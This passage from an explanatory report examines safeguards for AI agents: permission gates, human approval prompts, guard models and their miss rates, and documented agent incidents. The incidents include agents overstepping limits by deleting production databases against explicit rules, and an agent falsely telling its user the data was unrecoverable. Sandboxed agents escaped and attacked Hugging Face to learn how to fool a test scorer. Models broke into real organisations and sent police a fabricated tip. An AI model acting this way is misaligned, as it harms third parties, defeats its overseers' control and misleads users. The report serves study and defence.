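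Rules that take an agent's earlier actions into account catch some of these sequences. Sankar and colleagues' rules can require that the agent has looked up an order before changing it, or forbid a second change to the same order. *MENTOR* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may install software only after a vulnerability scan. But someone has to specify the dangerous sequence in advance, and the number of possible sequences grows very quickly with the number of tools.

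Other rules need context that isn't in any database. Ray's example is a rule against emailing personal information to anyone who isn't on an approved list. Software can check the list, but any method of judging whether the text contains personal information will make mistakes. A stricter check misses fewer violations but wrongly blocks more emails. In one of Ray's experiments, a gate that relied on a small model's judgement cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 runs. It did so by blocking 78 per cent of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25 to 18 per cent.

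*Sapien* (2026) tries to get the context from the user's request by having a model write rules for each task before the agent starts work. That should help when the request makes clear what the user wants, but it can't help much if this only becomes clear partway through the task.

A gate can also apply a correct rule to a false record. In the tests by Sankar and colleagues, a separate model simulated the confirmation screen and sometimes recorded that a customer had agreed when she hadn't. The gate then allowed the change, as designed.

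Finally, the enforcing software can itself be faulty. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) notes that researchers have documented vulnerabilities in sandboxes, and the breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was a failure of isolation. Designers also have to choose what happens when a gate crashes. Reddy and colleagues let the call through so that faulty gates don't block legitimate work. Sankar and colleagues block it, as does *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), which puts safety ahead of keeping the service running. For refunds and deletions, blocking seems the better default, because a customer can usually wait for a repair, and letting the call through would allow anyone who can crash the gate to get past it.

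### What the limits cost

The biggest drawback of enforced limits is that they also stop agents from doing legitimate work. On DTap, Sankar and colleagues let the agents read the customer's records and public data but change nothing. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent, but completion of legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent. For the telecoms agents, whose legitimate tasks rarely required changes, completion stayed at about 75 per cent while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 per cent. Read-only access therefore works well for an agent that answers questions but is nearly useless for one that has to make changes, such as booking flights.

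Even a low rate of wrongful blocks adds up over a long task. In the simulated replays by Sigdel and Baral, the strictest policy stopped 68 per cent of the corrupted calls and wrongly blocked 6.7 per cent of the harmless ones. If each harmless call had that chance of being blocked independently, a task of ten harmless calls would avoid a wrongful block only about half the time (0.933<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.50). In the replays, the share of tasks that finished properly fell from 36 to 7 per cent. The replays used fixed scripts, though, and a model might have found another way to finish.

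Some of this loss occurs because agents don't recover well after a block. *MENTOR* describes a run in which an agent kept repeating the same calls until the defence had blocked all 50, including read-only lookups. In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the agent first writes a plan, which is checked in full against the rules and then used to guide the agent when a call is blocked. The paper reports 1.7 times the average task success of the best alternatives, with no violations. Better recovery can therefore reduce the loss without loosening the rules.

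Someone also has to maintain the limits. Sankar and colleagues needed 45 rules and 583 lines of code to cover 43 tools in three simulated businesses, which are much simpler than real ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but a lot of work to maintain, because each new capability needs configuring. If the airline changes its cancellation policy, it has to update both the prompt and the gate. If it updates only the prompt, the agent will offer customers cancellations that the software then refuses.

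People may turn off limits that get in their way. Claude Code has a setting that turns off every permission prompt, which Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) observes that developers are tempted to give agents broad access from the start. It recommends judging limits by wrongful denials, delays and the burden on users as well as by the attacks they stop. Norman argues that the most dedicated workers are the ones who defeat security measures, propping locked doors open with waste baskets so that they can do their jobs. An airline employee who saw the baggage gate refuse 40 legitimate changes out of 42 would have good reason to want it turned off. If one switch controlled all four gates, turning it off would also turn off the cancellation gate.

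## Can a human approver or a second model do the checking?

Some permission questions are too open-ended for a gate to settle, such as whether a request to "clean up old branches" of a software project covers branches that colleagues are still using. Businesses usually leave such questions to a guard model or to a person who sees an approval prompt before the agent acts.

### What people do with approval prompts

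Most of the evidence comes from programming agents, which can ask for approval hundreds of times in a session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most commands are safe, so a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them, and the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's guard model for its programming agent, Codex, approves about 99 per cent of the actions it reviews.

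Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent shows them, so they do push back when they have something worth reading. But a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off, and 62 per cent of users have at some point either switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, someone who approves `python3 setup.py` approves whatever code the script contains.

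### One dangerous command, 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were in a coding study and worked in an environment built for it, but nobody told them which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic also tested the guard model in Claude Code's auto mode on the same commands.

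The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6 per cent) and the guard model blocked 937 (89 per cent). Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of them blocked, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction.

| | Guard model blocked | Guard model allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If the testers and the guard model had both checked every command, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the guard model did alone. Testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the guard model's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people and don't track any one person's attention over time.

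The testers had less reason to be careful than most users, since none of the code was theirs and nothing they approved could harm them. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic was also testing its own product, using the kind of commands it had built the product to block. The study is good evidence that people working through a long series of technical prompts miss most dangerous ones, but it is much weaker evidence about how well an engineer would review a change to her own company's database.

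Simon Willison, a software developer, accepts that confirmation fatigue is real. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) points out that the guard model still missed 11 per cent of the commands, and he would like more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

People do better when the prompts are easier to understand. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading her bank transactions. Participants who reviewed each action from a plain-language description blocked 59.6 per cent of those seven. The task was short and bad requests were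 common, so this is probably near the upper end of what to expect from ordinary users.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, varied the approval prompt. Their 80 volunteers made 960 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user allows an outside auditor to receive only totals, but the agent asks to send the auditor a file it built from raw invoices. Volunteers who saw a short description of the next step approved 55 per cent of the unsafe requests. The rate fell to 32.5 per cent when they also saw the exact details, the user's instructions and a full log. It fell to 24.2 per cent when the prompt also connected those facts and stated the consequence, though this last improvement could be due to chance.

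Volunteers took longer to decide with the better prompts, a median of 33 seconds with the consequences stated compared with 16 seconds for the short description, and they approved slightly fewer of the legitimate requests. Half a minute is reasonable for a payment to a new supplier, but people won't spend that long on each of 200 shell commands.

### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode combines fixed rules with a guard model. Anthropic's *Permission modes* gives the order in which the harness handles each action, which, leaving out some exceptions, is:

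1. The harness checks the user's and the company's own rules, which can allow an action, block it or require a prompt. Auto mode first sets aside very broad permissions, such as one that allows any Python program.
2. The harness lets through actions that only read, and edits to files in the project folder.
3. Everything else goes to the guard model, by default Claude Sonnet 5. In the design that Anthropic described in March 2026, the guard model first gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block if in doubt.
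4. If that answer is to block, the guard model looks at the same material again and reasons before deciding.
5. The harness runs an approved action. If the guard model blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can try something else. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user.

If the guard model fails to return a verdict, the harness blocks the action.

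The guard model sees the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and all of the agent's tool calls except simple lookups. The harness removes the agent's explanations, because the agent might argue that the user had implicitly agreed. It also removes the results of tool calls, because an attacker can plant instructions in them. A separate filter scans those results and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

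Withholding tool results from the guard model makes some decisions harder. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel job 4471, the guard model can't check whether the agent looked that number up or made it up. Anthropic accepts this drawback in exchange for protection against injection. It also found that showing the guard model both the explanations and the results made it worse at spotting overeager actions. Codex's guard model, by contrast, receives shortened tool results and can look things up itself.

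### How often the guard model is wrong

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the guard model, which then ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It measured misses on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped and on 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data.

| | First answer only (%) | Both stages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, real tool calls | 8.5 | 0.4 |
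| Misses, overeager actions | 6.6 | 17 |
| Misses, artificial data theft | 1.8 | 5.7 |

The second stage overrules most of the first stage's false alarms, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the first had caught. A business could use the first stage alone, but that would interrupt about one in 12 ordinary calls.

Seventeen per cent of 52 is about nine misses. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 30 per cent. The sample also isn't random. It contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it omits any overstep that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the guard model detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's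 history.

Outside researchers found much higher miss rates when they deliberately made the user's permission unclear. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found that auto mode let through 81 per cent of actions that went beyond the permitted scope. This was partly because the guard model never reviews edits to project files, which made up 37 per cent of all the actions that changed something. But it also missed 70 per cent of the out-of-scope actions that it did review.

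*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) tested newer versions of three products on the same kind of task. The guard models approved 54 per cent of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80 per cent in Qwen Code and 93 per cent in Codex. But for 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, neither the request nor the tool results contained the rule that made the action wrong. For instance, a user had asked the agent to delete old files without saying that it should delete only her own.

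When the researchers added a sentence stating the permitted scope, the guard models missed 8 per cent of the same actions in Claude Code, 20 per cent in Qwen Code and 20 to 26 per cent in Codex. They also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents themselves received that sentence and restarted the tasks, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Writing down what the agent may do therefore looks more useful than using a stronger guard model, though the sentences in this study were complete and correct, and a busy user's might not be.

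Since March, Anthropic has strengthened the guard model against attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, reducing its miss rate on those attacks from 12 to 7 per cent. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. People choose the mode to suit the work, which weakens the comparison. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when he works on live infrastructure. If many users do the same, the manual sessions contain more of the work in which serious harm is possible.

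### Is a guard model an enforced limit?

There is a fair case that a second model can do the checking. The harness, not the agent, enforces the guard model's decision, and the guard doesn't see anything the agent writes to justify its call. If the guard blocks a call, the agent is stopped just as it would be if a gate had rejected it.

But the verdict is learned behaviour. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the guard model in Claude Code judged the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times and approved 13, then 10, then 16 of them. Changing the model can also alter the verdicts in ways that nobody chose. When the researchers substituted the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, it refused all 197 requests that reached the second stage, and the harness treated each refusal as a block. Misses fell from 10 to 1, but wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134 out of 224 legitimate actions.

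The developers don't claim that their guard models are fixed limits. Trębacz and colleagues write that OpenAI's guard model "sacrifices determinism for expressivity", and they don't expect such systems to provide guarantees. In Claude Code, a user can tell the agent not to push code to the shared copy, and the guard model will block attempts to push. But the guard model rereads that instruction from the conversation each time, so it can lose the instruction when the software shortens a long conversation. Anthropic advises anyone who needs a hard guarantee to add a rule that blocks the command.

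A guard model is therefore more like training than like a gate. It can greatly reduce the number of bad actions, but unlike a cap on refunds, it doesn't let a business calculate its largest possible loss.

### Shared blind spots

A second model helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same ones, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer. Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code all use a guard model from the same developer as the agent, and in the tests by Yang and colleagues, Qwen Code used the same model as both agent and guard.

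Models may also score related models more leniently. *aipsy-judge* (2026) compared models as judges of chatbot safety. Google's Gemini gave its own replies an average score of 4.14, while judge models from two other companies gave the same replies an average of 3.16.

Switching to another developer's guard model should help somewhat but won't remove the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges from different vendors made many of the same mistakes. All three studies concern answers or grades, so it's uncertain how far their findings apply to tool calls.

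People and guard models may also miss the same dangerous commands. In Anthropic's study, the testers blocked 15 per cent of the commands that the guard model caught but only 5 per cent of the 116 it missed. Presumably some dangerous commands look harmless to almost any reviewer.

### When a person's approval still helps

A person often has information that a model doesn't, such as whose files the agent may delete. Asking a person works best when the question comes up rarely, a mistake would be serious, and the approval prompt makes clear what will happen. Plans meet these conditions better than single commands do, which may be why users reject so many more plans.

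The companies in Vorwerck's collection already reserve approval for such cases. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his own code but checks each review the agent writes of a colleague's work before it goes out. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

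Checking only at the end is too late for many tasks. In interviews for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), seven of eight participants were unhappy with agents that asked for confirmation only after finishing the work, because they had to search the whole history for the mistake. The best time to ask is just before a step that is hard to undo.

Showing people fewer prompts won't by itself make them more careful. In one version of Yan's experiment, a model handled the routine actions and referred ten of the 18 to participants, including all seven that overstepped. Participants blocked those seven 53.9 per cent of the time, no better than those who reviewed all 18. In another version, participants could set standing rules in advance, but for 114 of 140 rules they chose to have the assistant ask them each time. They then approved two-thirds of the oversteps it asked about.

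The airline could have its gate decide the clear cancellations and send only the doubtful ones to a clerk. In the case of the two friends who share a reservation, the clerk would probably be quick to approve a prompt that reads "cancel reservation 7QK4TZ", but is more likely to stop at one that reads "This cancels both passengers' seats, and only one of them has asked."

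## What went wrong in the agent incidents of 2025 and 2026?

An approval prompt can prevent only the actions that trigger it. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted a small company's live database with a single request, which the database's hosting provider carried out without asking for confirmation.

### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The company kept its data with Railway, a cloud host. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a programming agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On Friday 24 April, the agent took nine seconds to delete the storage volume that held the live database that customers were using, as Crane recounted in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

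PocketOS kept a Railway token, a credential stored as text, for managing its web domains. The agent found the token in a file and used it. Railway also accepted the token for deleting storage. Least privilege had therefore failed in two ways, because the agent could read a credential it didn't need and the credential allowed far more than managing domains. In sungkhum's thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, on Railway's help forum, customers asked for tokens with narrower powers.

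Written rules also prohibited the agent from taking destructive actions without approval. When Crane asked it to explain itself, it listed the rules it had broken and, according to Particle News, wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. Headlines called this a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The request, the token and the rules are better evidence because people can check them.

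Railway stored the backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too, and PocketOS's newest usable copy elsewhere was three months old. The outage lasted more than 30 hours. Rental businesses, which had no part in choosing the agent or storing the token, rebuilt their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The lasting loss was mostly time and business, because Railway later recovered the data, as both companies confirmed to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

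Crane blamed "systemic failures" at two vendors, Cursor and Railway. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, first replied that such a deletion "shouldn't be possible", according to gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026). Railway's technical post, quoted by Tom's Hardware, explained that customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through the web dashboard, but deletions made through the API took effect at once. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API, and daily.dev adds that the company now also delays the deletion of backups and is making it easier to set up tokens with narrower permissions. One forum member blamed Crane for leaving a production key "in a random file".

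The forum member has a point, but so does Crane. Railway had already built the right limit, but only for people clicking buttons, which agents mostly don't do.

### Replit, nine months earlier

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was nearly through a 12-day experiment in building an application with an agent from Replit, which also supplied the hosting. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change, but it existed only as an instruction to the agent, which deleted his production database anyway. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent's later statement that it had "violated explicit instructions" and "panicked instead of thinking".

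The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, he reported that the rollback "did work". If he had believed the agent and started again from nothing, its false statement would have harmed him more than the deletion did.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not touch live code (Fortune, 2025). NDTV reported that he also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation.

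In both accidents, the agent ignored a written prohibition and could reach the production data. Each host responded by changing its software so that the next agent to ignore an instruction would do less damage. The two cases are weak evidence about whether models improved in the nine months between them, because one accident at each time is compatible with almost any accident rate.

The Replit and PocketOS incidents differ in who could fix the problem. Replit built the agent, ran the database and chose the default settings, so Masad had no other company to blame when he apologised. Four companies had a part in the PocketOS incident: Anthropic trained the model, Cursor built the agent, Railway ran the storage, and PocketOS kept the token where the agent could read it. Cursor, Railway or PocketOS could probably have prevented the loss alone.

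### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In both deletions a limit was missing. The largest incident of 2026 began in an environment that OpenAI had deliberately isolated.

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in breaking into software to retrieve a hidden piece of text. It ran the agents in sandboxes without internet access. To measure what the models could do, it left off many of the safeguards in its released products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents escaped the sandboxes through previously unknown flaws, reached the internet, and entered Hugging Face's systems. An unreleased research model accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for a smaller part.

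At OpenAI's request, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research examined the events of 7 to 13 July. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. They also reached a customer of the cloud company Modal and an account at another service, and read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

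OpenAI first said that its models attacked Hugging Face to get the solutions to the test they were taking (Kahn and Forlini 2026, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*). METR and Redwood found that the agents did it mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any exercise without solving it, but they judged that the scorer might detect this. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for it, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

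No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the exercises, and these made up 93 per cent of the exercises discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded some similar shortcuts earlier. Gray Swan and others measure this kind of cheating. Here, the agents kept it up for days, with a great deal of computing power and no instruction that let them give up.

The agents still showed some learned safety behaviour. Some called the attack unethical and left. One wrote that it was "arguably unauthorized" but continued. Another paused, then resumed after a fellow agent posted "GO", much as Vaid's agents copied cheats that a teammate had got away with. But when agents share a message board, refusals by some do very little to protect the victim, because those that continue pass their discoveries to all the others.

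People had several chances to stop the agents. A team at OpenAI noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, which OpenAI rebuilt before restarting the tests. Hugging Face itself detected and contained the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

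OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's ordinary harness and system prompt. The size of this effect is striking because these measures work largely through the model's own judgement. Developers may therefore be testing models when they are most dangerous, which is a reason to isolate them more strongly during tests than after release.

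Hugging Face bore the cost of the clean-up. It first tried to defend itself with a leading American model, but the model's safeguards against hacking got in the way, so Hugging Face switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that he also pressed for more openness. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI.

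OpenAI accepted that the incident "should never have occurred" and called it a warning shot. It paused some training and strengthened its sandboxes. It also now requires staff to monitor models' reasoning in tests where models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Staff who receive the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop when a task is impossible.

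### Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations. A further search in August found a fourth incident, from January.

All four incidents began as exercises built by the same outside testing company, which Anthropic identified in July as Irregular. In the prompt, Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access and that it should retrieve a hidden piece of information, but not which systems were off limits. The models could reach the internet without escaping any isolation, because a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection live.

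| Model | What it did | When signs appeared that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Broke into a company that shared the fictional target's name and reached several hundred rows of its data | Recognised the company as real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran, and used credentials taken from a security company | Reasoned that it must still be in a simulation |
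| Unreleased research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |

The two organisations that Anthropic reached before its announcement had not noticed the intrusions, and without Anthropic's search they might never have learned who had been in their systems.

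In July Anthropic said the incidents were closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models' training, reasoning that the models had believed what they were told. It also said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". In September it withdrew much of its July explanation. It now thought the models had interpreted the evidence in whichever way let them continue, and had been reckless about harm. It added that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

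The revision is based on reruns of the incidents from different points. Clearer signs that the internet was real barely changed what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The research model, whose restraint Anthropic had praised in July, kept attacking in most of its reruns. In a simulated copy of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time, but only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

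In September, Anthropic attributed the incidents to both the missing limit and the model. It believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four, and that Claude should behave well when isolation fails. The cause also affects who is responsible, because Anthropic shares responsibility for a wrongly configured network with its contractor but is solely responsible for a reckless model.

Anthropic also tested which of its other safeguards would have helped. The guard model in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three incidents Anthropic examined closely. A separate monitor that reads the model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. This failure supports the decision to hide an agent's explanations from the guard model in auto mode.

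Meta made a similar disclosure on 5 August. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) quotes a statement in which Meta said one of its models had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service". Meta attributed the model's internet access to "a misconfiguration by Irregular", according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. Irregular had told Axios, for *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), that it was still investigating the Anthropic cases. The contractor's environments were involved in both Meta's and Anthropic's incidents, but the two developers described its role rather differently.

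### The false police tip

In one incident that involved no hacking, Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It filled in and sent the tip form, claiming to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page didn't describe a suspect.

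Anthropic had connected a Claude model to the live web and told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. As Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts, the instructions didn't mention forms. A person given the same list would know not to invent evidence about a killing. The model sent police a false homicide tip through a web form, and no software stopped it, although a rule that blocks all form submissions is one of the simplest to enforce.

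The police marked the tip as spam and never passed it to investigators, so the harm was small. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 or 8 October, depending on the account. The department called the delay "unacceptable" and said, in TechRadar's *Anthropic's AI submitted a false tip-off about an unsolved murder*, that AI companies must take "all appropriate steps necessary" to restrict their models. Anthropic believed Claude had been producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. That may well be right, but the tip could still have misled a detective who followed it up.

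Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the fake murder tip among several kinds of misconduct that Anthropic considers much less severe than the break-ins. In another case, Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. Like the PocketOS incident, this shows that an agent that finds a working credential may treat it as permission. Stan's *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026) reports that Claude models also filed visa forms. Anthropic has cut its internal evaluations off from the live internet until it trusts its monitoring, and concedes that training alone is not yet enough.

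### Which layers failed

| Case | Training or instructions | Enforced limits |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Agent broke a written rule against destructive actions | Token too powerful, no delay on deletion, backups in the same volume |
| Replit | Agent ignored the code freeze | No separation between development and production data |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Hundreds of agents attacked an outside company | Isolation existed and failed |
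| Anthropic's four incidents | Models continued despite signs that targets were real | Isolation missing through misconfiguration |
| Meta | Model exploited an outside service | Isolation missing through misconfiguration |
| Police tip | Model invented evidence, and instructions omitted forms | Nothing blocked form submissions |

Every row of the table has an entry in both columns, largely because of how incidents become public. There is no incident if the model declines to act, and an attempt that an enforced limit blocks is only recorded in a log. Only cases where both the model's learned safety and the enforced limits fail make the news, so the table doesn't show which fails more often, or how many deletions a 48-hour delay or a narrow token has already prevented. A few limits did work even in these incidents. For example, the public registry removed Mythos 5's malicious package after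 about an hour.

Like the user reports collected in Reward Hacking in the Wild, these cases give no failure rate. The closest estimates come from the developers' tests, and they depend almost entirely on what is counted. Anthropic's July search found six bad runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but many of the 141,006 may never have had a live connection, and the search missed the fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs when the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave it internet access with its cybersecurity safeguards off. That rate is nearly 5,000 times the one from the July search.

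Public knowledge of incidents also depends on who chooses to speak. Crane's post drew millions of readers, and a founder with a smaller following might have lost the same data unnoticed. Google's Gemini guessed its way into three companies' websites during a test in May, and Google disclosed it only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a September report. Developers also keep full transcripts of their tests, while an ordinary business may not keep them for its agents. The record therefore covers laboratories much more than businesses that connect agents to their own refunds, bookings and customer files, though those businesses probably have more to lose.

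## When is the business or person who granted access liable?

Nobody can sue an AI agent. The law treats a company as a person that can own money, sign contracts and lose a lawsuit, but an agent has no such status and nothing to pay with. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", but this never became law. In 2024 Utah forbade its public bodies to recognise AI as a legal person.

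Someone harmed by an agent therefore needs a person or company to hold liable. She can argue that the agent's act counts as the deployer's or user's own, or that somebody was careless. The first argument is usually better for her, because she doesn't need to know how the agent works or what a careful business would have done. It works well for contracts and statements, but much less well for damage such as a deleted database.

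These old rules are now important in the United States because the White House wants lawsuits, rather than new regulation, to keep AI safe. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that experts doubt whether existing law covers agents that go rogue.

### Contracts that nobody read

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every US state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start or respond to a transaction without a person reviewing it. Under section 14, such a program can form a contract with a person or with another program. Two programs can do so even if no individual knew what they had done or looked at the terms. According to the official comments, the program is a tool of whoever uses it, so the contract binds that person or business.

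Section 14 establishes only that a contract can exist. Ordinary contract law determines its terms and whether a mistake undoes it. Suppose a traveller asks her assistant for the cheapest ticket to Portland, meaning Portland, Oregon, and it buys a non-refundable one to Portland, Maine. The airline received a normal order and had no way to know it was wrong.

Under the usual American rule, someone who makes a serious mistake in a contract can get out of it if the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. But this doesn't apply to someone who took on the risk of the mistake, and a traveller who lets software buy tickets without checking them has arguably done that. She will probably have to pay unless she notices in time to cancel under the airline's 24-hour rule.

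Section 10 of the same Act lets individuals avoid the effect of a mistake they make while dealing with a business's software, if the software gave them no chance to correct it and they report it promptly. The section fits her case poorly because her own software made the error, and most online shops give buyers a chance to correct errors on a confirmation page, which the assistant would have clicked through.

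The best-known judgment on mistaken deals between programs comes from Singapore. In 2017 a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange led to trades with another firm, B2C2, at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades and B2C2 sued. In 2020 a majority of the Court of Appeal ruled for B2C2. Since a program has no knowledge, the judges looked at what B2C2's programmer knew when he wrote the trading software, and found that he hadn't planned to exploit anyone's mistake.

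Their reasoning covers deterministic programs, which always do the same thing with the same input. A language model often responds differently to the same input, and nobody wrote down its steps in advance, so a court would have to decide whose knowledge counts instead. The obvious candidate is the user who gave the instructions, though she may know very little.

A business whose agent makes an absurd promise has a better defence, because the customer can see that it's absurd. In December 2023 a visitor got a Californian car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a new Chevrolet for one dollar. The dealer didn't sell him the car, and if the visitor had sued, he would have had great trouble persuading a judge that he thought the offer was serious.

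Contract law also helps people who lose something they have already paid for. If one of two friends asks to drop out of a trip and the airline's agent cancels the whole reservation, the airline has broken its promise to fly the other friend. He doesn't need to prove that anyone was careless, because a business that fails to perform a contract is normally liable however hard it tried.

### False statements

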